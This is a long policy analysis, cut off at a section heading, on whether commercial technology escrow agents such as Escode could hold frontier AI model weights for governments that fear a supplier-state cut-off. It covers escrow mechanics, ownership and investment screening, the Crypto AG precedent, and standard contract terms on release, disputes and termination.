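# Commercial technology escrow agents as holders of frontier AI weights

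## What technology escrow is and why governments might use it for AI weights

Technology escrow is a contract in which one party gives a copy of something valuable, usually software, to a second party, which holds it and releases it to a third if certain events occur. Businesses have bought this service for decades to protect themselves against losing a supplier. A government that relies on a foreign AI model has a similar worry, but it could lose access even if the supplier is financially sound and willing to continue, because the supplier's own state may forbid it to serve foreigners. Whether a commercial escrow firm could help in that case depends first on what it would hold.

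### Weights and access

An AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT is a very long calculation that uses numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output improves. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one or two bytes each, they take up a few terabytes, which fits on a handful of ordinary disks. *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), treats the weights as in effect a single computer file. Anyone who gets the file can use the model as if they had trained it themselves, without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars that training requires, though they still need enough computing power to run it.

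Most users never receive a model's weights. They send a question to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and receive an answer. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that an API shows users the model's behaviour but not its weights. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, limit their usage, update its safeguards, cut off a user or shut the model down, but loses these powers over any copy that someone downloads. The paper gives this as a reason not to publish the weights of the most capable models. The same powers are risks for customers, because the developer can monitor their use, change the model's safeguards or end their access.

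### A bank and its supplier

A bank might license payment software from a small supplier. The supplier gives the bank a working program but keeps the source code, the text from which its programmers build the program, because anyone who has it could copy the product. This suits both sides until the supplier goes bankrupt and leaves the bank with a payment system that nobody can repair.

In an escrow agreement, the supplier (the depositor) gives a copy of the source code (the deposit) to an independent firm (the escrow agent). The bank (the beneficiary) may claim that copy if an event named in the contract (a release condition) occurs. *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), a guide from Escode, a firm that sells escrow services, divides the work into four stages: deposit, maintenance, verification and release.

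The supplier first uploads the code and the instructions for building the program to a secure vault. During maintenance, that copy is updated to match the version the bank is running, often by software that copies changes from the supplier's own files every day. For verification, the escrow agent's engineers check that the files are intact and free of malware, and at the more expensive levels they build the program from the deposit alone. If the supplier fails, the bank claims the deposit from the escrow agent, and the bank's engineers or a contractor use it to keep the payments running. The bank may use the code only for this purpose and may not sell it. By this time the supplier has usually stopped trading, and no public authority has a reason to keep the code from the bank.

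### A government in the bank's place

For AI weights, a government would take the bank's place and an AI developer the supplier's. The developer would deposit the weights and whatever else is needed to run them. Escode already sells a similar service called "AI escrow". The deposit covers weights, hyperparameters (the settings that governed training), descriptions of the training data and a hardware specification. For products built on another company's model, it can also include access keys. Those keys would be useless if access to the model were cut off, so a government would have to insist on the frontier weights themselves.

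A government would also use escrow to guard against a different event, an order from the developer's own state to cut off access. The common release conditions Escode lists include insolvency, an end to support, a material breach of contract, a change of ownership and a failure to keep the deposit up to date, but not such an order. A government could argue that a cut-off amounts to an end of support, but it would be safer to name the event in the contract. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that ordinary continuity planning had missed this danger because the provider has not failed but is legally required to withdraw, which it cannot fix by working harder.

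The danger became real in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US order against foreign access. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described this as the first real use of a "kill switch". Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, later visited Washington and made guaranteed access his first request, but he came home without even an informal assurance, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

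Reiners also thinks the fear is overblown. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive tools than shutting down the sales of the country's most profitable companies. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from one case, but expect a tool that has worked once to be used again. Governments can use escrow without settling this disagreement. Banks pay for escrow even though they don't expect their suppliers to fail, because a failure would be expensive and a remedy afterwards would come too late.

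This protection is narrow, though. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht sorts the risks for countries that import AI into three levels: the seller raises prices, the seller squeezes supply, or the seller's country cuts the buyer off entirely. Escrowed weights address the last risk. They do little about squeezed supply, because the shortage there is in computing power. Leicht's remark that nobody can stockpile AI capability is therefore half right, since a government can stockpile weights but must separately find the machines to run them.

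A simpler way for a government to get a copy of a model is to download an open-weight one, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments keep such models on their own machines, but these models perform worse than the best closed ones. They cite a joint British and American assessment from July 2026 in which models tried to exploit 41 recent software flaws. The open-weight model Kimi K3 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of them, while the best closed models averaged about twenty, though the assessors had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards.

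A developer could also give its weights directly to an approved government under a licence, but it would then have to trust the government to keep to the terms. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that users put Meta's open-weight models to military use although the licence forbade it, and concludes that legal terms offer little protection once the weights are out. Those weights were public, and a single government under contract would be easier to monitor, but the developer would be no more able to take the weights back. Under escrow, a copy exists outside the developer's control, but the beneficiary cannot access it until the event that the escrow guards against has happened.

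### What the government needs

A government in this position has four needs, and any escrow agent that offers to hold its weights should be judged by how well the agent meets them.

A government needs the escrowed copy to be complete and current. Weights can't be used without code to run them, and an old copy loses value quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company network as the best model from eighteen months earlier. A government that received an eighteen-month-old deposit would be defending itself with roughly the weaker of those two models.

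The copy also has to be safe from theft, since every additional copy gives thieves another place to steal from. The damage would spread much further than in the bank's case, where a theft mostly hurts the supplier. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The beneficiary might then be attacked with the model it had paid to keep in reserve.

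The comparison with the bank fails when the weights would be released against the wishes of both the developer and its home state. When a supplier goes bankrupt, the law supports the contract. In a cut-off, the claim arises because of the law of the developer's home state, and even a developer willing to hand over the weights may commit an offence by doing so.

Finally, nobody must get the weights before the release conditions are met. The developer cares most about this because a released file cannot be recalled, and it will not deposit the weights unless it is confident they will be kept safe. This matters to the government too, since a developer that expects leaks will withhold its best model.

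The last two needs conflict, because any procedure that lets a government take the weights over the developer's objection also makes it easier to take them on a false or premature claim. The risk is greater because a cut-off can be brief. The June cut-off of Fable 5 ended in less than three weeks, but a release of the weights in the first week would have been permanent. A longer waiting period guards against that mistake but leaves the government without the model during the wait.

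### Published proposals

Escrow has appeared in writing on AI mainly as a way for a powerful state to bind itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use an AI-based military advantage to dominate them. The US would place money, assets or perhaps computing resources with an independent third party, and forfeit them if it broke its word. The most promising version puts AI chips in a country that the US has little control over. American users could still run them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach.

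The paper gives three difficulties. It is unclear when the US should get its property back, a sum large enough to deter a state with very powerful AI may be politically impossible, and such a state might take the property back by force. Weights differ from such property because they can be copied. A developer that deposits a copy can keep using the original, so forfeiting the copy would not be a punishment in the sense the paper intends. The deposit is useful only for what the beneficiary can do with it. Force remains a problem because a state could prevent a release by freezing or destroying the copy, without recovering it.

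Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes the closest arrangement to escrowed weights. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Nine founding states would run a joint project: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its weights and distribute parts among the founders, and two thirds of them would have to agree to decryption. This is meant to stop the US from seizing the project for itself.

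Decryption takes two thirds of the nine founders, so six of the other eight could in principle decrypt the weights without the US. But under the note, releasing weights is also a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders, and the US has 52 per cent of the votes. On paper, the US could therefore veto a release that the encryption would allow. Anyone who splits a key among several holders will face the same question of whether the people able to use the key are the people the contract authorises to use it.

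Other proposals use custody of weights for different purposes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and an oversight body decides whether to grant the key. This would stop a developer from deploying a model without approval, which is nearly the opposite of keeping a foreign customer supplied. *AI Security Priorities* mentions that hardware-enforced custody of weights could support verifiable international commitments on access. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a US-led public-private partnership with allies that would carry out frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI, not to hold a copy for a customer who fears losing access.

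In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized economies build frontier models together instead. Their argument applies equally to escrow and API access, since a government that receives finished weights had no say in how the developer trained them.

No known proposal names a commercial escrow agent as the holder of frontier weights for a government. The escrow industry and the AI policy literature have so far developed separately.

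### Why a private firm at all

The best argument for using a private firm is that it already exists. Escode has template agreements, engineers who test deposits, and published prices: £750 to £1,250 to set up an ordinary agreement, £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain it, and from £1,500 to above £15,000 for verification. It also offers a contract in which many customers share one deposit, which would suit a group of allied governments. These prices are for business software, and a frontier model would cost far more to guard and test. Still, the legal form is ready and three parties can sign a contract in weeks, while Belfield estimates that the kind of institutions he describes may take years or decades to build.

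A firm also takes no part in diplomacy. A state that held the weights could make their release part of an unrelated bargain, as has already happened with access to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China as one of the conditions for getting American technology. The members of an international body have disputes of their own, which could also affect a release. An escrow agent is paid whichever government is in favour, and it has to decide only whether the release condition has occurred.

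An escrow agent's reputation gives it a reason to decide honestly whether to release a deposit. Clients pay it mainly for being trustworthy, and a single wrongful release or refusal would lead its other clients, such as banks and airlines, to doubt their own contracts. This incentive works best while the agent's other business is worth more to it than whatever someone might offer or threaten over one deposit. Frontier weights would make that condition unusually hard to meet.

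A contract can also be enforced in an ordinary court. The customers who lost access in June usually had no contractual remedy. A government with an escrow contract would have one, against a firm with an address and assets. Escode advises customers to choose a dependable governing law, such as English law, so that the agreement holds wherever the developer is based. Courts can rarely enforce a diplomatic assurance. However, a court order is useful only if the firm is free to obey it, which depends on where the firm is based and who controls it. These can change during the contract, and Escode passed to new owners in May 2026.

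## The escrow firms and who owns them

Part of the business now called Escode has had three owners since the start of 2021. The first was Iron Mountain, an American company that older discussions of escrow often name as a possible custodian. Iron Mountain still stores companies' paper records, backup tapes and other data, but it left the software escrow business in June 2021, when it sold its Intellectual Property Management unit to NCC Group, a British cybersecurity company that already offered escrow.

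### From Iron Mountain to TDR Capital

NCC Group agreed to pay $220 million (£156 million) for Iron Mountain's IPM business, which had more than 6,000 customers and revenue of $32.9 million in 2020, according to CIR Magazine's *Iron Mountain to sell IPM business to NCC Group*. NCC Group completed the purchase on 8 June 2021 (NCC Group, 2021). In March 2024 it renamed the combined business Escode, which it called the largest provider of software escrow in the world (NCC Group, 2024).

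A year later NCC Group was considering selling Escode, which it confirmed in April 2025 after press speculation (Alliance News, *NCC says investigating potential sale of Escode business*, 2025). In January 2026 it agreed to sell Escode for £275 million to funds managed by TDR Capital, a British private equity firm, and the sale went through on 29 May.

Escode is small but profitable. It has 275 employees and over 9,000 customers, according to TDR Capital's *Escode*. NCC Group's *NCC announces the sale of its Escode business* (2026) reports revenue of £66.5 million for the year to September 2025 and adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of £30.9 million. Revenue grew by only £0.5 million that year while EBITDA grew by £2.5 million, so most of the EBITDA growth came from lower costs. Guarding frontier weights would raise its costs, because Escode had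 only £0.2 million of tangible fixed assets at the time and would have to build or rent almost everything a highly secure site needs.

The £275 million price was equivalent to $370 million, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised TDR. That is in the same range as the cost of training a frontier model, so anyone rich enough to train such a model could also afford to buy the company that holds a copy of one. The buyer would choose the people who guard the deposit, but would not own it or have any right to use it.

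### Who is behind the new owner

TDR's funds bought Escode through two companies. Herringbone Acquisitions Limited, the British one, took over a Jersey holding company, and Herringbone Acquisitions Inc., the American one, took over the Delaware company that runs Escode's American business.

When TDR asked the Australian competition regulator to clear the purchase, it applied together with Estoril Coinvest SCSp, a Luxembourg partnership that would hold a minority stake under a shareholders' agreement. The public entry, ACCC's *TDR and Estoril* (2026), describes Estoril as a co-investment vehicle managed by a private equity firm, but does not name the firm. This is not unusual, since private equity firms seldom publish the names of their investors, who may include the investment funds of foreign states but normally have no say in how a company is run. A government about to entrust weights to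 Escode would still want the names and the shareholders' agreement, which would show whether Estoril can appoint a director or see confidential information.

NCC Group also still provides services to Escode, which it used to own. According to NCC Group's *Completion of the sale of Escode* (2026), it will supply IT support, finance, personnel and governance services for twelve months, and can extend the IT services by six. The two companies also have a separate contract for cybersecurity services. Until at least May 2027, some of the people who keep Escode's systems running will therefore work for its former owner. NCC Group may itself be sold. Its board was still considering a sale of the whole company in April 2026, according to its *FY26 H1 Trading update* (2026). A check on Escode's owners would miss this, so a government should also ask who administers Escode's systems.

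### Smaller rivals

The other escrow firms are mostly private companies. Codekeeper is in the Netherlands, Escrow London in Britain and EscrowTech in the United States. None of the three trades on a stock exchange, so a government would have to ask each one who owns it and require a truthful answer in the contract.

Choosing a rival to Escode would change which state has the most direct power over the escrow agent. A European government worried about an American cut-off might prefer the Dutch firm to the American one. But TDR calls the market "highly fragmented" and sees potential in add-on acquisitions, so a government that chose a rival to avoid Escode could find a few years later that Escode had bought that firm.

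### What a change of owner means for a government

When an escrow firm is sold, the deposit stays where it is, and at first the same engineers look after it under the same contract. But the new owner can replace those engineers, cut the security budget or decide whether to fight a court order. The sale also changes which other states can put pressure on the owner.

Private equity ownership also reduces how much the public can find out about Escode. As a listed company, NCC Group had to publish Escode's results and announce the sale when it signed the agreement, so customers knew who the buyer would be four months in advance. A private equity firm has no stock-exchange duty to warn customers about its plans. It buys companies to resell them, usually within several years, while a government might want its deposit guarded for decades.

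An escrow agent probably still has reason to behave honestly to protect its reputation even if its owner holds it only briefly, as long as the next buyer can discover any problems. TDR will want a good price when it sells, and a scandal over a deposit would drive away both customers and buyers. The incentive is weaker for problems that take years to come to light, such as a quiet reduction in security staff, because TDR may have sold the firm by then.

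Customers seem to have had no power to stop the Escode sale. NCC Group made completion conditional on separating the two businesses and on regulatory approvals. It did not require consent from Escode's customers or list their objections among the risks to the deal. If thousands of contracts had contained a right of veto, the seller would have had to address it. Escode (2026) told clients that the new owner would keep investing in its products, and did not ask them to approve the sale or invite objections.

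The usual contract clause against assignment, which forbids a party to pass the contract to someone else without consent, would not have helped them. TDR bought the companies that own and run the business, so the company that had signed each contract remained a party to it and assigned nothing. To cover such a sale, a contract needs a change-of-control clause, which applies when someone new gains control of a party. Escrow customers already have similar protection against suppliers, since a change in the supplier's ownership is a common release condition. A government would need the same protection against the escrow agent.

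Such a clause should require notice before the sale and let the government and the developer reject the buyer or move the deposit to another agent. A right to terminate the contract would not be an adequate substitute, because using it would end the protection the government had paid for. If the developer's home state has already restricted exports, moving the weights to a new agent abroad may be unlawful, so the government has to be able to act before the old owner leaves. Escode may resist these terms, because one customer's veto could lower the price of the whole business. A separate subsidiary that holds only the weights would reduce the problem, since a government could have a say over the sale of that subsidiary but not of the rest of the business.

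### Investment screening

Britain and the United States can both intervene when someone buys an escrow agent. In Britain, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister review anyone's acquisition of control over "entities and assets in, or linked to, the UK" (UK government, *Acquisition of CPI Intermediate Holdings, Inc by Iceman Acquisition Corporation*, 2024). Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in 17 sectors before completing them. Software escrow is not one of these sectors, but an escrow agent that holds frontier weights might fall under artificial intelligence, data infrastructure or critical suppliers to the British government.

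The minister can block a deal, reverse it or attach conditions, and had made 25 such orders by the middle of 2024, according to HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Two and a half years on* (2024). HFW says the minister looks at a buyer's links to hostile parties more than at its nationality. Conditions can affect how a business runs day to day. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) cites examples including security audits, reports to the government and, for the buyer of Manx Telecom, a senior executive to oversee a new cyber security group. Because the Act also covers assets, a minister might be able to review the release of weights from a British vault to a foreign government.

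The American reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that dates from 1975. Latham & Watkins' *CFIUS Key Questions Answered* (2025) traces the president's power to review foreign takeovers to a 1988 law. Under the Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the committee has jurisdiction over any deal that could give a foreigner control of an American business. Congress extended that jurisdiction in 2018 to some investments that fall short of control. Two deals involving Escode fell within the committee's jurisdiction. A British company acquired an American escrow business in 2021, and funds under a British manager acquired it in 2026. By then, almost half of Escode's revenue came from the United States, according to TDR Capital.

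It is not publicly known whether either country screened the 2026 sale. NCC Group said only that it needed approval from "certain antitrust and other regulatory authorities". The Australian regulator cleared the deal on competition grounds on 17 March, but NCC Group was still waiting for other approvals on 30 April. The delay could have been due to a security review in Britain or the United States, or equally to a slower competition review elsewhere. The British government's silence proves little, because the existence and course of a review normally remain confidential, as DLA Piper (2025) explains in discussing the sale of a British defence business that took almost eight months to approve. The public learns of a review when the minister issues an order, and most deals clear without one.

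Screening would protect a foreign beneficiary only incidentally, because British and American reviewers each assess whether a deal endangers their own country. If Japan depended on a deposit in Manchester, it would have no formal part in the British review and no right to see the result. Its interests might even conflict with the reviewer's, because a condition that gave the British government more influence over Escode would make the firm look less independent to Japan. The conditions also may not last. In the case of CPI Intermediate Holdings, a notice revoked an earlier order.

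### Crypto AG and hidden ownership

Screening and change-of-control clauses both depend on somebody knowing who the owner is. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, hid its owners from its customers for almost half a century. It made cipher machines that governments used to encrypt messages to their spies, soldiers and diplomats. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) revealed that the CIA had jointly owned the company with the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, and that the two had rigged the machines so that they could read the messages. More than 120 countries bought from Crypto AG, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed on alone until it sold the company's assets in 2018.

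The two agencies bought the firm in 1970 for about $5.75 million, according to the Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's investigation. A Liechtenstein law firm used ordinary company law to hide their ownership. It put the shares behind a series of shell companies and used bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the certificate and don't require a name in a register. According to a German history of the operation, the agencies paid the lawyers more for their silence than for their work. Only one member of the new board knew about the CIA.

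Customers had reasons to suspect Crypto AG. Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992, and the publicity led the Swiss federal police to investigate it in 1994 and 1995. The police closed their inquiry without establishing who owned the company. But Swiss foreign intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned it, according to *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The intelligence service kept this from the country's political leaders and used what it learned to break the weak ciphers itself. The committee found that the service's cooperation with the Americans was lawful, and observed that Switzerland's image of neutrality makes Swiss companies attractive as cover.

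Escode is not known to have secret owners, as Crypto AG did, and its controlling owner has announced its ownership. But an escrow agent that held frontier weights for several governments would be at least as tempting to buy as a maker of cipher machines, and some of the checks a government might rely on would not have revealed who owned Crypto AG.

A share register would have been useless, because bearer shares leave no name to record. Modern beneficial ownership rules require companies to name the people who ultimately control them. These rules might have exposed the arrangement, because the lawyers could no longer have hidden it just by keeping quiet. They would have had to lie to the authorities and risk prosecution. But an official given a plausible false name would have needed some other reason to doubt it.

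A normal audit would have found a healthy company whose sales more than tripled between 1970 and 1975. An auditor who traced the profits past the registered shareholder might have discovered more, because the BND delivered the CIA's share in cash in an underground car park, but company auditors don't usually trace profits that far. The directors would mostly have given honest but mistaken answers to questions. A security review by the Swiss state might have identified the owners, but after 1993 customers could not have relied on the state to warn them.

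Customers could not rely on one another to speak up, either. Swissinfo reported that the states that had been spied on stayed notably quiet even after the story broke, because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. Concern for its reputation restrains an escrow agent only if the clients it betrays are willing to talk.

Technical inspection seems to have been the check that worked. The GPDel believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, and considers it important that they could examine the machines and even influence their design. A foreign government could demand similar access to an escrow agent's vault, but copying by the owner would be harder to detect than a weak cipher. An expert could find a weak cipher by examining the machine, but could not tell from the deposited file whether the owner had copied the weights. Inspectors would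 have to depend on access records kept by the owner's own staff, unless the government or someone else it trusts controls the key needed to read the deposit.

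## What a standard escrow contract obliges the agent to do

Even an escrow agent with an honest, publicly known owner owes its customers only what the contract promises. Escrow firms work from standard forms, few of which the public can read in full. One of those few is Iron Mountain's three-party escrow form from 2016, an exhibit in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget's *Agenda* (2018). In June 2018 the committee, which is part of the Louisiana legislature, considered a software contract for the part of the state police that oversees video gambling.

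Escode now runs the business that used this form. Customers can download sample agreements through its web page *Software Escrow Agreements*, but no current Escode form appears to be publicly available. Signed agreements are also hard to find. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bought escrow services from NCC Group in March 2024 and published the order, *G-Cloud 13 Call-Off Contract* (2024), but redacted the details of the escrow agreement as commercially sensitive. The Iron Mountain form can still be compared with older NCC wording, Escode's public descriptions of its terms, and a template from its rival Escrow London.

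### Release conditions in the standard forms

The Iron Mountain form was plainly written with a failing supplier in mind. A beneficiary may ask for the deposit only if the depositor has breached the main contract so badly that the beneficiary must take over the depositor's work, has stopped functioning as a going concern or operating in the ordinary course, has had a receiver or similar official take charge of its property, or is bankrupt. The parties also agree that the escrow supplements the main contract under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a customer keep its rights to licensed technology when a bankrupt supplier abandons the licence.

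An order from the developer's home state is not one of the four grounds, and a government would struggle to fit it under any of them. A developer that stops serving foreigners but keeps selling at home is still a going concern. Its business is arguably no longer "ordinary", but companies ordinarily obey the law. Breach seems a more promising ground, but the main contract will probably excuse a developer that stops because the law requires it, in which case there is no breach.

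The older NCC wording expressly rules out that argument. In the version in Law Insider's *Common use of Release Events Clause in Contracts*, a failure to maintain the software counts only if the owner defaulted "without legal justification", and a binding order from its own government is about as strong a justification as a developer could have.

Some escrow firms use wider language. Escode's *Software Escrow Release Management* gives the example of a supplier "unable or unwilling" to meet agreed maintenance or service obligations. A form used by the American firm SourceFile (2000) covers any event that shows, with reasonable certainty, the depositor's "inability or unwillingness" to fulfil its obligations. A developer under an export order is unable to serve its foreign customers. But both wordings apply only if the developer has an obligation to fulfil, so neither would apply if the main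 contract suspended the service whenever the law forbids it.

Escrow rights can also depend on the main contract staying in force. Under the older NCC wording, the customer must declare that its licence was valid up to the event it complains of. Under Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), ending the service contract also ends the beneficiary's escrow rights, unless one side disputes within 30 days that the contract has ended. If a developer responded to a cut-off order by terminating its contracts with foreign governments, a government that failed to object in time would lose its escrow rights just when it needed them.

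### How long an undisputed release takes

The beneficiary starts the procedure by sending Iron Mountain a written request. Iron Mountain has five business days to notify the depositor, by express mail or some other method that proves delivery. The depositor has 20 business days from the day the notice is mailed to send contrary instructions. If none arrive, Iron Mountain may release the deposit once any undisputed fees are paid.

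Those 25 business days come to five weeks, or slightly more if there is a public holiday. The form authorises Iron Mountain to release the deposit after the depositor's time runs out, but sets no deadline for doing so.

The June 2026 cut-off lasted 18 days. If a government had applied under this form on the first day and the escrow agent had notified the developer within the hour, the developer would still have had ten days left to object when access came back. If the agent had taken its full five business days to give notice, the developer would have had 17 days left.

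Other forms are faster. Alex McCulloch of Escode told O'Connell (*Software escrow*, 2024) that the company's standard terms give the owner 14 days to object and that the parties can agree a different period. Escode's earlier guide, *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021), gives ten business days from the mailing of the notice, which is usually also 14 calendar days.

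| Form | Published by | Time to object | Who settles a dispute | Deadline for an undisputed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Mountain, 2016 | Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget | 20 business days from mailing | An arbitrator in Boston, or a court | None |
| NCC, older wording | Law Insider | 14 days from delivery | An expert, within 14 days if practicable | None |
| Escode, as described in 2024 | O'Connell | 14 days | An independent expert | None given |
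| Escrow London, 2020 | Escrow London | 10 business days from sending | An arbitrator in London, on documents alone | 10 business days after the time to object |

Under Escode's terms, a government could have received the weights on about the fourteenth day if the release condition had covered the cut-off. It would have gained four days of use, less the time it needed to get the model running, and the developer would have permanently lost control of a copy.

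### A signed denial stops the release

All these timings assume that the developer does not object, which is likely only if it has gone out of business. In a cut-off, the developer is still operating and has lawyers. It may sincerely believe that no release condition has occurred, or its home state may tell it to object. Even an executive who wants the government to have the weights might worry that letting the deadline pass would count as helping with an unlawful export.

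To object to a release, the depositor's authorised person signs a statement, on company letterhead, that the release condition has not occurred or that the depositor has cured it. The form does not require evidence or an oath. Iron Mountain must then keep the deposit until both parties give instructions to release it, the depositor withdraws the objection, an arbitrator settles the dispute or a court makes an order.

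Under the older NCC wording and the Escrow London template, an officer of the beneficiary must make a statutory or notarised declaration that the event has occurred, while an officer of the depositor can answer it with an ordinary signed statement. In England, knowingly making a false statutory declaration is a crime, so the government's official would risk prosecution for a false claim, but the developer's would face no such penalty for a false denial. One escrow agreement on Contracts Finder, the British government's site for public contracts, is a little stricter with the supplier, who must send documents to support a statement that it has fixed the problem.

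Under the Iron Mountain form, a disputed request goes to arbitration in Boston. The depositor and the beneficiary each choose an arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who decides the case. Written arguments are limited to ten pages and the hearing to two days. These limits would keep the case short once it began, but there is no deadline for choosing the arbitrators or for the decision. A foreign government would also have to make its case in the United States, under Massachusetts law, for the release of a deposit that the United States had just forbidden it to have.

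The expert procedure in the older NCC wording is better suited to an emergency than the newer one. NCC's managing director appoints the expert, who is to decide within 14 days of the referral or as soon as practicable afterwards, and the decision is final unless it contains an obvious error. Under the newer terms that McCulloch described to O'Connell, Escode chooses the expert. If either side objects, the two sides have seven days to agree on someone else, and if they can't, an arbitration institution appoints the expert. A developer could object to delay the appointment, but it could not prevent it.

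In the Escrow London template, the arbitrator or expert decides only whether the release event existed when the depositor sent its denial. Suppose a similar contract made loss of access to the model a release condition. The developer denies the loss on the tenth day, access returns on the eighteenth, and two months later the arbitrator rules that the loss was real. The escrow agent would have to release the weights to a government that had been using the model normally for weeks.

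Under the Iron Mountain form, an attentive developer can avoid this result by objecting that it has cured the problem. But Iron Mountain may rely on the last address it has for each party, and a notice still counts if it cannot be delivered because the recipient failed to update its address. If the developer's named contact had left and nobody had told Iron Mountain, even an unfounded claim could succeed after 20 business days without a response from the developer.

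### How the escrow agent can leave

The Iron Mountain agreement lasts a year and renews annually. The beneficiary can end it alone on 60 days' notice, but the depositor needs the beneficiary's consent to end it or take back the deposit. This protects a government beneficiary against a developer that changes its mind.

After the first year, Iron Mountain can also leave on 60 days' notice without giving a reason. The depositor and the beneficiary may then jointly instruct it to send the deposit to another escrow agent. If it receives no joint instructions within 60 days of the notice, it returns physical deposits to the depositor and erases electronic ones. A depositor that wants to end the escrow at that point therefore only has to refuse to sign the instructions. Even with joint instructions, if reasonable attempts to deliver the deposit to the new agent fail, Iron Mountain returns it to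 the depositor after giving the beneficiary 30 days' notice.

For a bank this is a small risk, because its supplier wants to keep it as a customer and so has good reason to sign. In a cut-off, the developer might refuse to sign because its home state objects. The escrow agent might also leave because of the cut-off. If the agent's home state or a new owner wanted it to withdraw, it could give notice, wait 60 days and erase the file without breaking any promise.

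Escrow London's template shares this weakness with Iron Mountain's. Escrow London can also leave on 60 days' notice "for whatever reason". It then makes the deposit available to the depositor for another 60 days, after which it may delete the material. The template has no procedure for passing the deposit to a successor.

Iron Mountain may end an escrow sooner if undisputed fees remain unpaid 30 days after a written warning, and in the meantime it has no duty to provide the service. Any party may pay the debt, so a government that sees the warning can prevent termination by paying it. Under the DWP's order, NCC Group must give at least 90 working days' notice, about 18 weeks, before ending the contract over unpaid, undisputed sums.

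A developer can also let the deposit go out of date without ending the escrow. Iron Mountain has no duty to ask for new versions or to tell the beneficiary that none have arrived. For $450 a year, it will send the developer a reminder at least twice a year and then tell the beneficiary the date of the last deposit. The duty to update the deposit comes from the main contract, so a government would have to enforce it against the developer.

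A successful release also ends the agreement. The beneficiary keeps the version it received, but the escrow agent no longer holds newer versions for it. If a cut-off lasted years, the government would still have only that version.

### What the escrow agent promises to do

Iron Mountain promises to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to provide its services, and warrants that it will do so in a commercially reasonable manner consistent with industry standards. It must protect the confidentiality of the deposit at least as carefully as it protects its own secrets, and always with at least reasonable care. These are ordinary promises for a business service, and they hold the agent to the standard of other escrow firms, whose clients mostly deposit business software. A firm could meet that standard and still protect frontier weights badly.

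The escrow agent's duty at release is even narrower. Under the form, Iron Mountain does not investigate or decide whether a release condition has occurred, though supporters of a private custodian might expect it to. It relies on instructions from the one person each customer has authorised, and it need not check whether what that person tells it is true. Escrow London likewise disclaims any duty to determine the facts in a certificate or to check the signatures. The agent tracks the deadlines and forwards the parties' letters, and someone else decides the matter if the letters conflict.

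Escrow agents have good reason to follow a procedure instead of judging the merits of a dispute. An agent that judged the merits could be wrong, and the losing side would sue it. A firm that only follows a procedure is also easier for both sides to trust, since it has less opportunity to favour either. But the reputation that was supposed to keep the agent honest therefore gives a government less assurance than it seemed to. The agent could freeze a justified claim for a year without damaging its reputation, because freezing disputed claims is what it promised to do.

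If the dispute puts the escrow agent at risk, the agent can use interpleader, a procedure in which someone holding property that two others claim asks a court to decide between them. The holder claims nothing for itself and can usually leave the case once the court has control of the property. English courts now call this a stakeholder application.

Under the Iron Mountain form, the firm may start an interpleader "in its sole discretion", in any court with jurisdiction and regardless of anything else in the agreement. A government that had negotiated a quick arbitration could therefore end up in a slow lawsuit that neither it nor the developer had chosen. The depositor and the beneficiary would normally split the escrow agent's costs equally, although the winner can recover its share from the loser.

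Escrow London may do the same if anyone even threatens to sue it, and may "deposit the Deposit Materials with the clerk of that court". A court clerk has no suitable place to keep the weights of a frontier model, though the procedure is sensible for a disputed sum of money or the source code of a payroll program. The court might also be in the country that ordered the cut-off.

### Whether the escrow agent is a fiduciary

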